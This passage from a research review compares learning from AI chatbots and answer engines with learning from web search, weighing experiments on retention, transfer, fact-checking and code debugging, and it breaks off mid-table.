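Another tradition in psychology, John Sweller's cognitive load theory, gives reasons to expect some people to learn more when someone else does the work. It starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Beginners who try to solve a problem by trial and error use most of that capacity to find the next step and have little left for noticing the general pattern. A worked example, which lays out a problem with its full solution, lets them concentrate on the pattern.

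Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this with algebra in 1985. Students who studied worked examples spent less time learning than students who practiced by solving problems, and they later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. A 2023 meta-analysis by Barbieri and colleagues put the average benefit of worked examples in mathematics at about half a standard deviation, as large as the typical testing effect in teaching. However, the advantage in the 1985 experiments applied only to problems with the same structure as the examples.

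On this theory, much of the effort in a web search is wasted. The pharmacy student learns nothing about drugs while she closes a cookie notice or works out that a page is an advertisement. Even reconciling four pages could overwhelm someone who does not yet know what an ACE inhibitor is. A clear paragraph might teach her more if, like a worked example, it shows the reasoning. It could explain that ibuprofen makes the body hold on to salt and water, and then why this works against certain tablets. An answer that just tells her to avoid the combination leaves out those steps.

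Worked examples help less as learners gain knowledge and can even hinder them, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. Giebl's programming data loosely fit this pattern. Attempting the problem first helped students with some programming experience (64% against 55%) but made little difference to those with none (48% against 46%). The difference between the two groups' benefits was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

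Cognitive load theory and the Bjorks' account both accept that effort helps only learners who know enough to use it, but they differ over how soon a learner reaches that point. The same answer engine could therefore help a beginner and hold back a third-year student who asks the same question.

### Four predictions for answer engines

Together, these findings suggest four predictions about people who learn a topic from an answer engine instead of ordinary search. "Deficit" means how far they score below people who used ordinary search when both groups take the same test without help.

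- (a) On an immediate test, they do as well as searchers or better.
- (b) On a test days or weeks later, they do worse.
- (c) Their deficit is larger on questions that require transfer than on questions that require only recall.
- (d) Their deficit is smaller if they commit to an answer of their own before they read the AI's.

Prediction (a) does not depend on the premise that searching works like generation. An answer engine gives its user the relevant facts at once, and in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments the students with the most exposure to the text were ahead after five minutes. Cognitive load theory predicts the same for beginners. The premise counts against (a), because the generation effect appears within minutes, so if searching works like generation, searchers might be ahead from the start. A study that found this would contradict (a) but strengthen the case that answer engines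 harm learning.

Prediction (b) does need the premise. Without it, searchers and answer engine users are both readers, like the students who read the passage in all four periods, and there is no reason for one group to forget faster. A delayed deficit alone would not prove the premise, since answer engine users might have spent less time on the topic. Testing people twice, at the start and after a delay, helps separate these explanations. If answer engine users start level with searchers and fall behind later, that points to missing effort, whereas a deficit from the start could come from having read less.

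Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, derived a version of (b) from the Bjorks' work and predicted that students who studied with ChatGPT would forget faster. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%. But there was no test at the start, and Barcaui assumed both groups began at 100% when drawing their forgetting curves. The result is equally consistent with the ChatGPT users forgetting faster and with their having learned less in the first place.

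Prediction (c) has the weakest support. It depends on the premise about searching and on a second premise, that the work of searching teaches something general, such as the habit of asking which class of medicine a warning applies to. The Bjorks expect difficulties to help with transfer, and Karpicke and Blunt found that recall practice helped students with questions that required inference. In the study by Mayrhofer and colleagues, however, the recall group scored 71% on inference questions, lower than the three groups that drew concept maps, which scored between 75% and 81%. That test had only two inference questions, so the result is weak evidence. A study can check (c) only if it tests people after a delay on both familiar and new material. Churina and colleagues did this by testing people ten days later on claims they had already seen and on new ones.

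Prediction (d) follows most directly from memory research. Interfaces that ask for an answer first depend on the pretesting effect, which occurs when people guess and are then given the answer, so it requires no assumption about search. But whether the deficit shrinks depends on whether searchers also guess first. The 223 students in Giebl's trivia experiment recalled 46% of the hard answers when they were shown them and 52% when they googled them, a gap of 6 points. Guessing first raised these figures to 50% and 59%. The gap therefore falls to 2 points if only the people shown the answer guess first, but grows to 9 if everyone does.

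## Learning from AI answers compared with learning from search

Several research teams have assigned people to learn about a topic from either an AI chatbot or a search engine, then compared the results. In the largest set of experiments, chatbot users wrote less detailed accounts of what they had learned. On most tests of knowledge, however, chatbot users did about as well as searchers. Only four of the studies tested people days or weeks later, and their results conflict.

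### What people write afterward

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, report seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 people. They expected chatbot users to gain shallower knowledge than web search users, because people who read a summary don't have to find sources and combine them. If so, chatbot users should know less even when both groups see the same facts.

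In the basic task of *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), people used either ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked to learn about an everyday topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. They then wrote advice for a friend. The ChatGPT users felt that they had learned less and put less effort into the advice, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts.

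In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how the writers had researched it. They found the advice based on AI answers less helpful, informative and trustworthy than the advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These ratings are useful because the other evidence relies partly on people's reports of their own learning. But a reader can judge only how trustworthy gardening advice sounds, so the ratings don't show whether it was correct.

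To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given its users fewer or duller facts than Google, Melumad and Yun ran a version in which both groups saw the same facts, either in one AI summary or spread over separate web pages. In another version, everyone used Google, but some people saw its ordinary links and others its AI Overview. The summaries led to shallower knowledge both times. This is some of the best evidence that the form of an answer matters as well as its content. The reason is still unclear, because people may spend longer reading when the same facts are spread over several pages, and reading time was the best predictor of learning in most studies of ordinary search.

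In another version of the experiment, people used a chatbot that included live web links with its summaries. They still reported shallower knowledge than the searchers. Melumad explains that once people had the summary, they had little motivation to open the sources. Links let users compare sources, but few people seem to do so, in this experiment or in everyday use of Google's summaries.

The main weakness of all seven experiments is that none tested participants' knowledge. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers assessed depth of knowledge using participants' own reports, human judges and text-analysis software. Someone who has learned a lot about gardening can still write only a few lines of advice to an imaginary friend. Because the ChatGPT users put less effort into writing, their advice may understate what they knew. PsyPost's *Learning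 from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants received the same payment however good their advice was, so they had little reason to try harder.

An earlier experiment also found weaker written work. In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 students used either ChatGPT or a search engine to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, then recommended what a friend should do. The ChatGPT users found the task less mentally demanding but gave poorer reasons for their recommendations.

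Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues expected the same result but did not find it. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. They then had 194 people use either a search engine or a chatbot to look up a debated question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Searchers listed an average of 2.58 arguments they had not listed before, and chatbot users listed 2.77. The researchers also scored each person's explanation of their opinion from 0 to 4, with up to two points for coherence and two for considering other perspectives. Searchers averaged 2.85 and chatbot users 2.82.

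This null result is precise enough to make a large deficit for chatbot users unlikely on this task, though a small one is possible. Based on the published standard errors, the true difference probably lies between 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more new arguments for chatbot users. The two groups also rated their own learning almost equally (3.85 out of 5 for chatbot users and 3.88 for searchers), which contradicts Melumad and Yun on the measure where the two studies are most alike.

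However, most adults have already heard the arguments about school uniforms or vegetarian diets, so they had little to learn from either tool. The chatbot users also spent longer on the task (479 seconds versus 329). They may have needed the extra time to learn as much as the searchers, or they may have spent it reading long replies that added little.

Divekar, Guerra and Gonzalez (2025) had 20 people use both ChatGPT and Google, and compared essays they wrote before and after. The conversations with ChatGPT were richer than the Google searches, but people did not learn more from them. With only 20 people, the study provides little evidence about whether they learned less from ChatGPT.

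### Knowledge tests taken soon afterward

Prediction (a) was that people who learn from an answer engine do at least as well on an immediate test as people who learn from search. The results of three of the four studies with suitable tests are consistent with it.

In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, Akgun and Toker (2025) taught data privacy to 123 information systems students. After each of three lectures, the students did a practical task with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no tool, then took a quiz without the tools. The first task covered basic facts about European data protection law and cookies. On the first quiz, the ChatGPT group averaged 82.6 out of 100 and the Google group 79.1, compared with 66.0 for the textbook group and 60.2 for students with no tool. The ChatGPT and Google groups also scored close together on the second quiz (67.9 and 66.6), which was on applying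 the law to a company's website. But all the students had attended the same lectures, so the tools accounted for only part of what they knew.

Yang and colleagues, whose survey of teachers appears in the first section, also ran an experiment with 92 university students. Each studied one topic with ChatGPT, another with Google and a third with a textbook, on separate days. The topics were the solar system, statistical sampling and databases. After each 40-minute session, the students drew a map of the concepts they had learned and answered nine multiple-choice questions. Scores with ChatGPT and Google did not differ significantly, and both were higher than scores with the textbook. The textbook was a PDF with keyword search switched off, so students may have spent much of their 40 minutes looking for the right page.

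A third experiment, *Search+Chat* (Yang, Urgo and colleagues, 2025), asked 40 people, all from a university mailing list for undergraduates, to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half used ordinary web search. The other half saw search results beside a chatbot that automatically wrote a paragraph of background for every search. This setup resembles a Google page with an AI Overview more closely than a chatbot alone does.

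The people with the chatbot clicked on about half as many search results as the people who only searched (a median of 5 compared with 9.5) and spent 13 minutes reading web pages, compared with 21. Yet their median normalized gain, the share of the available points that a person gains, was higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.26 (p = 0.067). They had started with lower scores (a median of 50% compared with 61%), and normalized gain may not fully correct for that. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that reading fewer sources means learning less.

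Mittal and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a longer study. They asked paid volunteers to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning. Half used ChatGPT and half used Google. To keep AI summaries out of the results, the Google group added "-ai" to every search. At the end, everyone took a 17-point test with nine multiple-choice and four open-ended questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86.

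The difference is sizable, at roughly half a standard deviation, but the evidence for it is weak. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069 and call the result a trend. That p-value fits their other figures only if the test was one-sided, counting only differences in Google's favor. An ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.14. The data are compatible with anything from a 0.4-point lead for ChatGPT to a 2.9-point lead for Google.

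Many people also dropped out or had to leave because their diary entries were poor. Of the 40 people who started in each group, 14 finished with ChatGPT and 21 with Google. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable after this many people leave. The true deficit may be larger than measured if people who disliked learning from ChatGPT left and its most capable users remained, or smaller if conscientious people found it frustrating and left. The quiz at the start does not help much in checking for such differences, because it had only three questions.

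### Judging sources and checking facts

The daily diaries in the nutrition study are more revealing than the test scores. Participants described how they had looked for information each day, and Mittal and colleagues sorted what they wrote into types of behavior. The table shows how many entries mentioned each type.

| What the diary entry describes | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
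|---|---|---|
| Choosing information by how credible it seemed | 0 | 43 (31%) |
| Checking a fact against another source | 3 (3%) | 27 (19%) |
| Checking a fact against one's own knowledge | 4 (4%) | 4 (3%) |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9 (9%) | 62 (44%) |
| Starting with a narrow or personal question | 32 (33%) | 5 (4%) |
| Taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 46 (47%) | 9 (6%) |

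None of the ChatGPT entries describes choosing information by its credibility. One Google user clicked on a result from the US National Institutes of Health because the source was reputable. Another trusted an article but looked at several other websites to be sure. A list of links almost forces people to make such choices, since they have to click on something. ChatGPT gives one answer, and users have to decide to look elsewhere to check it. In three entries, ChatGPT users wrote that they intended to verify something but did not describe doing it.

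These counts come from 14 and 21 people who each wrote several entries, so one careful person can shift them a good deal. One person wrote two of the three ChatGPT entries about checking another source. People also leave things out of diaries, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as measurements. Still, the gap in credibility judgments is wide enough that a few unusual diarists are unlikely to explain all of it.

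Even among Google users, about four in five diary entries mention no check against a second source. The diaries show that ChatGPT users got less practice at judging and comparing sources. How much this matters depends on how much people learn from that practice, and the study did not test whether people who checked more became better at spotting false statements.

The diaries also show that the two tools supplied different things. A Google user who searched for the recommended amounts of protein, fat and carbohydrate found a dietitian's blog that gave the percentages. A ChatGPT user who asked much the same question got a meal plan and an offer of a shopping list. That user later intended to have ChatGPT do all their meal planning, which they had always found overwhelming. They may eat better, but they have less reason to learn how to plan meals.

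### Knowledge tests after a delay

Prediction (b) was that answer engine users do worse than searchers after days or weeks. The strongest support would be finding that they do as well as searchers at first but worse later, because that would suggest they formed weaker memories rather than read less.

Akgun and Toker's results lean that way. They tested their students again three weeks after the last task, with reworded questions. On the basic facts about data protection, the ChatGPT group fell from 82.6 to 65.5 and the Google group from 79.1 to 67.8, so ChatGPT users went from 3.5 points ahead to 2.3 points behind. But individual scores varied so widely that a gap this small between groups of 38 and 29 people could easily be due to chance. The two groups also followed a broadly similar pattern. Both scored much lower on the later test, while the textbook group rose slightly from 66.0 to 67.6,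 which left all three groups almost level.

That pattern fits the previous section's argument that people who use search engines already do little recall practice and so have little to lose. If memory depends on effort, both Google and ChatGPT may have made the task too easy. Alternatively, the textbook group may have had less to forget.

In the *Search+Chat* experiment, people retook the test a week later. Their median gain was 0.38 with the chatbot and 0.17 without it. Both medians had fallen by 0.09, so there is no sign that the chatbot users forgot faster. Yang, Urgo and colleagues describe the chatbot's advantage as less pronounced than before because the difference was further from statistical significance (p = 0.208), but the gap between the medians was still 0.21.

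Yang and colleagues retested their 92 students after two weeks and found no significant difference between ChatGPT and Google. They nevertheless concluded that the chatbot was worse than books for long-term retention. Their reason was that the gap between the two had narrowed since the first test, when the textbook scores were much lower. Students who used ChatGPT had not fallen behind, however. They had lost some of a lead. (*Easy Come, Easy Go?*, which an earlier section mentions as a study with a delayed test, is a later version of the same paper and not a separate experiment.)

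Only Barcaui found that AI users did clearly worse on a delayed test. In that trial, business students in Brazil had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation about a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the rest could use web search, course notes, textbooks and library databases, but no AI. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. The trial had no test at the start, so the lower score could mean that the ChatGPT group learned less or that they forgot faster.

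The difference in study time supports the first explanation. The ChatGPT users reported spending 3.2 hours on the work, and the others reported 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. The remaining gap might come from the way ChatGPT users studied, but its size is less certain than the paper suggests. Barcaui gives a range of 0.19 to 1.11 points, but the standard errors in the same paragraph of the paper imply a range of about zero to 1.3.

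The test also fits the task oddly. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, so many questions covered subjects the student had only heard classmates present. It isn't obvious why using ChatGPT to prepare a talk on one subject would make someone worse at questions about the others. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI, either. If some of those students used it secretly, the true effect of ChatGPT could be larger than the trial found.

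### Questions that need more than recall

Prediction (c) was that the deficit would be larger on questions that require transfer (using knowledge in a new situation) than on questions that require only recall. Transfer matters for oversight because a reviewer has to catch errors that no lesson covered.

The nutrition study offers some support. Mittal and colleagues compared the groups on each multiple-choice question and found significant differences on two, both of which they had written to test "critical learning", the ability to apply or evaluate what one has learned. When asked to interpret a nutrition label, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. When asked to compare animal and plant sources of protein, 21% and 57% did, respectively.

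The opening quiz had also included the label question, so comparing the answers shows whether the harm was erosion or forgone learning. The Google group improved from 13 correct answers out of 21 to 20, while the ChatGPT group went from 9 out of 14 to 8. ChatGPT users hardly got worse at reading labels but missed the improvement that the searchers made, which is forgone learning.

Two significant results out of nine questions are not strong evidence, though. If there were no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 in nine independent tests would be about 37%. A standard correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the two results had p-values of 0.01 and 0.04.

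Missing information seems a more likely explanation for both deficits than a lack of effort. People in the ChatGPT group complained that the chatbot never showed them a real nutrition label, and one fetched packets from the pantry to practice on. Others noticed that it recommended meat by default. Someone who had never seen a label or read about plant protein would struggle with these questions, however hard they had worked. A chatbot that displayed a photograph of a label might remove the first deficit without requiring users to think any harder.

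Akgun and Toker's study is a better test of prediction (c) because it included easy and hard material and tested students after a delay. The third task was the closest in these experiments to reviewing an AI's work. Students had to evaluate a company's privacy notice against the law, find the gaps and suggest improvements. On the later test, the ChatGPT group scored 39.9 on this material and the Google group 40.6. On the second task, which required students to apply the law, the ChatGPT group scored slightly higher (64.5 against 63.1). ChatGPT users trailed most on basic facts, which is the reverse of the prediction, but none of the three differences was statistically significant. Students who had used no tool scored highest on the privacy notice (44.2), though not significantly.

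### Why the studies disagree

The table summarizes the main experiments. "Higher" and "lower" describe AI users relative to people who only searched, except in Barcaui's trial, where the comparison group also had books and course notes.

| Study | People | Measure | Delay | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | 10,462 in seven experiments | Self-reports and written advice | None | Lower |
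| Stadler and colleagues | 91 | Written recommendation | None | Lower |
| Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues | 194 | New arguments and quality of reasoning | None | No difference |
| Mittal and colleagues | 35 who finished | 17-point test | None after an eight-day study | 1.24 points lower, not significant |
| *Search+Chat* | 40 | Normalized gain | None, then 1 week | 0.21 higher both times, not significant |
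| Yang and colleagues | 92 | Nine multiple-choice questions | None, then 2 weeks | No significant difference |
| Akgun and Toker | 123, of whom 67 used ChatGPT or Google | Quiz on basic facts, out of 100 | None, then 3 weeks | 3.5 points higher, then 2.3 lower, neither clearly different from zero |
| Barcaui | 85 who took the test | 20 multiple-choice questions | 45 days | 11 percentage points lower |

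The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Both studies that found a clear immediate deficit judged people by advice or recommendations they had written, while the studies that gave multiple-choice tests right after a single session found no deficit. Perhaps AI users take in the facts but don't connect them well enough to explain them, which a multiple-choice test would miss. Or perhaps they know as much as search users but try less hard when they write. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues also judged people by their writing and found no difference, so the measure can't explain all of the disagreement.

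The topic probably matters too. Textbooks agree on osmosis and the orbits of planets, and one clear explanation may serve a beginner better than six overlapping web pages. Advice on gardening or diet depends on circumstances, so learners have more to gain from seeing how different sources handle it. Yang and colleagues note that their well-established science topics also gave ChatGPT few chances to make mistakes. We can learn little from these experiments about subjects on which the AI is often wrong, where users have the most to gain from comparing sources.

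Small samples exaggerate some of the disagreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, a study needs about 175 people in each group. *Search+Chat* had 20 per group, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 or larger. Several of the results listed as "not significant" are therefore compatible with a moderate deficit, a moderate benefit or no effect. Only Melumad and Yun had enough people to detect small effects reliably, and they did not test knowledge.

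The study that found the one clear deficit after a delay also had the longest delay. That fits the idea that forgetting takes time to show, but whether students had been tested earlier may matter as much. In the three studies with shorter delays, everyone had already taken a test straight after studying. Taking a test is recall practice, which slows forgetting, so the first test may have protected the ChatGPT users' memories. Yang and colleagues also had students write their own questions, answer them in notes, review the notes and draw a concept map, whichever tool they were using. Barcaui's students took no earlier test, although they did give a presentation. Roediger and Karpicke avoided this problem in their memory experiments by giving half of each group an immediate test and the other half a delayed one, but none of the chatbot studies did this.

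The effect of motivation is harder to assess. Melumad and Yun's participants had no financial reason to write good advice, whereas Yang and colleagues offered a 20% bonus to students whose test results were in the top 10%. People with something at stake might question a chatbot harder and remember more. But Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues paid participants a flat £3.39 and found no deficit, so low stakes do not always produce one. In Yang and colleagues' study, students with higher grades scored better with every tool. In recordings of 15 students using ChatGPT, those with high grades spent more time reading replies thoroughly and rereading earlier ones, while those with low grades mostly skimmed.

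A more promising explanation is how long people choose to spend on the task. Across four studies, AI users did worse only where they spent less time. Yang and colleagues gave every student the same 40 minutes, and the ChatGPT users did as well as the searchers. In *Search+Chat*, where everyone could take up to 40 minutes, people with a chatbot did at least as well as those without. Barcaui let students decide when they had done enough, and the ChatGPT users stopped much sooner and scored lower. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues also let participants stop when they liked, but the chatbot users spent longer than the searchers and learned about as much.

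If time is the main reason, the harm depends on how people use the time an answer engine saves them. A pharmacy student who spends the rest of her half hour asking follow-up questions might lose nothing, while one who closes the app after the first paragraph would learn less. Outside the laboratory nobody makes her stay for 40 minutes, so the studies that let people stop early are closer to everyday use. But four studies that differ in many other ways cannot establish that time is the main reason, and Melumad and Yun's participants did worse even though they were free to keep asking questions. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would assign people to a chatbot or a search engine, fix the study time for half of each group, and let the other half stop when they liked.

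## Detecting errors after the AI is taken away

Most experiments that compare AI answers with search test what people know about a topic. Reviewers have to use such knowledge to tell correct material from incorrect material, which is a different skill. Some researchers have therefore let people use an AI, taken it away, and asked them to judge claims or find faults on their own. This is the most direct test of the claim about answer engines because it measures unaided error detection after AI use.

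### Judging new claims ten days later

The study closest to the claim is a fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues. They asked 961 US adults to judge claims from news and social media as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". One true claim was that the language app Duolingo apologized for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson, and one false claim was that insecticide-treated bed nets harm people's health.

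Before giving their final judgments, people did one of four things:

- The summary group read a verdict from Althea, the researchers' own AI system, with its evidence, its sources and the rating that professional fact-checkers had given the claim.
- The guided group explored the evidence with Althea as a chatbot. They chose whether to look at the claim's source, earlier fact-checks, other evidence or opposing views, and the chatbot asked for their opinion along the way.
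- The self-search group checked the claims on their own, using whatever websites and tools they normally would.
- The news group read unrelated news and checked nothing.

Reading Althea's summary is much like using an answer engine. About ten days later, everyone who came back judged five new claims without Althea. All groups except self-search also judged again five claims from the first session. The table shows the share of correct judgments.

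| Group | First session | New claims, ten days later | Old claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 84.0% | 60.8% | 57.5% |
| Guided AI | 83.5% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | 77.1% | Not tested |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 49.3% |

With Althea's help, people did about 11 points better than the searchers. But on new claims ten days later, the searchers were 16 to 18 points ahead, and both AI groups did about as well as people who had read unrelated news.

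This pattern is forgone learning rather than erosion of judgment. If using Althea had damaged people's judgment, they should have done worse than the news group, who had neither used the AI nor practiced checking anything. But the published test statistics imply a margin of error of about 8 points either way for this comparison, so the study could have missed a small amount of erosion.

Little of the AI's help on the old claims lasted. Among people who came back, the summary group had originally judged 85.2% of claims correctly and the news group 58.2%. Ten days later, that 27-point lead had shrunk to 8 points. AI users kept a small advantage on claims they had seen before but had none on new ones. This resembles prediction (c), that AI users' deficit is larger on questions that require transfer. However, that prediction compares AI users with searchers, who never judged the old claims again.

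Althea's guided version was meant to leave more of the thinking to the user. People who used it tried more ways of checking (an average of 4.0 out of five, compared with 3.1 in the summary group), but they were no better at judging new claims. This may be partly because the chatbot gave users the answers. In a sample conversation about Duolingo, it offers its own interim decision after the user comments on the source, then reports that the fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim true.

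### How far to trust the searchers' lead

AI users missed out on learning only if searching would have taught them more. The only evidence that it would have comes from the self-search group, which is the weakest part of the study.

Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people to the other three groups but recruited the searchers later. The searchers were similar to the other groups in age, gender, education and politics. But unlike the others, they did not take the reasoning test or answer the familiarity questions, so nobody can check whether they were better at this kind of task from the start.

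Only 45.8% of the searchers came back for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session and those who did not had scored 71.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. To test how much selective dropout might matter, the researchers assumed that low scorers had stayed away and removed the top-scoring 32% to 38% of the returning searchers to compensate. The searchers' lead fell to between 4 and 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. This test is harsh and shrinks the sample by about a third, but it shows how uncertain the size of the lead is.

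The follow-up quiz differed too. Searchers judged only the five new claims, while everyone else judged ten, half of them old, so the others may have tired or paid less attention to each claim.

The searchers' lead is also surprisingly large. In the first session, with the whole web available, they scored 14 points higher than the news group. Ten days later, supposedly without the web, they scored 16 points higher on claims they had never seen. If they did work without it, one short practice session helped about as much as having the web open. A simpler explanation is that some of them looked up the new claims. The researchers had invited them to use any website in the first session, and the paper describes no check on whether they did so again. But the searchers rated the second session only 3.5 out of 5, when almost every other session got at least 4.4, which may mean that many of them did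 struggle through it unaided.

It is also unclear how much of the checking the searchers did themselves. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly every claim, so a search about Duolingo and J.K. Rowling could lead straight to the Snopes verdict. That might explain why searching improved accuracy here but made people more likely to believe false stories in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, which used news too recent to have many rebuttals. Some searchers may even have asked a chatbot. The instructions allowed any tool, and the researchers did not record what people consulted.

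Churina and colleagues also note that part of the gap may reflect the disruption of losing the tool rather than a difference in skill. The AI users practiced with Althea and then worked without it, whereas the searchers worked without it both times.

The other three groups were randomly assigned, so their results support a narrower conclusion, that a session with an AI fact-checker did not noticeably improve people's judgment of new claims. It is still uncertain whether searching would have improved it. A better experiment would assign all four groups at the same time, give them the same quiz, and record their screens during it.

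### Four weeks with a persuasive chatbot

One session may be too short for people to lose a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or AI-generated. A chatbot then discussed each item with them and argued for the correct answer, and they judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

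Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points when people talked to the chatbot. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed.

The judgments people made at the start of each session, which were also unaided, suggest a more temporary effect than erosion of skill. By week 4 they were only 6.8 points less accurate than in week 0, which was not a statistically significant difference (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7), and accuracy had been slightly higher in week 2. People who had lost the skill should have done badly at the start of a session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness, or a brief dependence on the chatbot, may explain part of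 the larger fall.

The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People might have cared less by the third session even without AI. The researchers spread 49 news items across the sessions, so the later fakes may also have been harder to spot.

If the effect is real but brief, it still matters for people who check some work with an AI and some without. A moderator who has just watched a chatbot debunk four pictures may look less carefully at a fifth that she checks alone, and she may not notice the change. In the study, 18 of the 67 participants were skeptical of the chatbot at first, but they became more confident in it over the weeks, and some of them said it had taught them to spot false information.

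### Sensitivity and bias

People who miss more fakes may have become worse at telling fakes from real items, or just less willing to call anything fake. The percentage of correct answers does not distinguish these explanations. Psychologists distinguish them with signal detection theory, which uses the hit rate (the share of fakes that a person flags as fake) and the false alarm rate (the share of real items that the person wrongly flags).

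Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well someone tells the two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. A person who flags fakes and real items at the same rate has a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing.

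Bias, written c, measures how reluctant someone is to say "fake":

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

A c of 0 means the person leans neither way, and a positive c means they lean toward saying "real". The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference and assume equal numbers of fake and real items.

| Judge | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
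| At first | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Later, less sensitive and more reluctant | 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Later, only more reluctant | 50% | 15% | 68% | 1.04 | 0.52 |

In both of the later cases, the judge misses half of the fakes. If she has only become more reluctant to flag items, her supervisor can fix the problem by telling her to be more suspicious. That doesn't work if her sensitivity has halved, because to catch 70% of the fakes again, she would also have to flag 50% of the real items.

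Rani and colleagues report accuracy but not d′. People in their study missed more fakes but did not raise noticeably fewer false alarms, so the pattern resembles that of the judge who has become both less sensitive and more reluctant to call something fake.

A bias toward calling claims false could also have affected the results of Churina and colleagues. Of the ten claims for which they list first-session results, six were false, two were true and two were mixed. Someone who called every claim false would have scored about 60%, the same as the news group. If the new claims at the follow-up were also mostly false, searchers could have scored higher because one short session of checking rumors had made them more suspicious of claims in general. Separate figures for true and false claims would help show whether this happened.

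### Learning a programming library

Reviewing code is a more realistic test, because software engineers increasingly check programs that an AI has written. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All 52 then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

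The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The quiz tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code (debugging), tell what a piece of code does (code reading), and understand the ideas behind the library (conceptual questions). The gap was largest on debugging, which is the closest of the three to catching an AI's mistakes, and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with 26 people in each group, differences between question types are much less certain than the overall gap.

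Still, the screen recordings suggest a reason. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how it worked before they could continue. AI users read plenty of code, which may be why they did relatively well at reading it, but they had less practice at working out why code fails.

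Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four who had the AI write all their code averaged 39%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code had the lowest average, 24%. They were also the slowest, so spending longer on a task does not guarantee learning. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the averages don't show what would happen if a manager told everyone to ask conceptual questions.

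The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when an AI does it, but points out that they may do more tasks. A programmer who learned 75% as much from each task with AI would break even if she completed a third more tasks in the same time. In this experiment, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, far too little to make up the difference. Goedecke argues that this result understates what AI can do, because half of the AI users retyped some or all of its code instead of pasting it, and the assistant was GPT-4o, already an old model.

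People could do more tasks with a faster assistant, but they might learn less from each one. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which need less involvement from the user. Doing more tasks helps only if people learn from them, and someone who never debugs gets no more practice at it by completing twice as many projects. The experiment lasted about an hour and had no delayed test, so it cannot show how these effects add up over a career.

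### Giving up sooner

Using an AI might also make people less willing to make an effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without a penalty.

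| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
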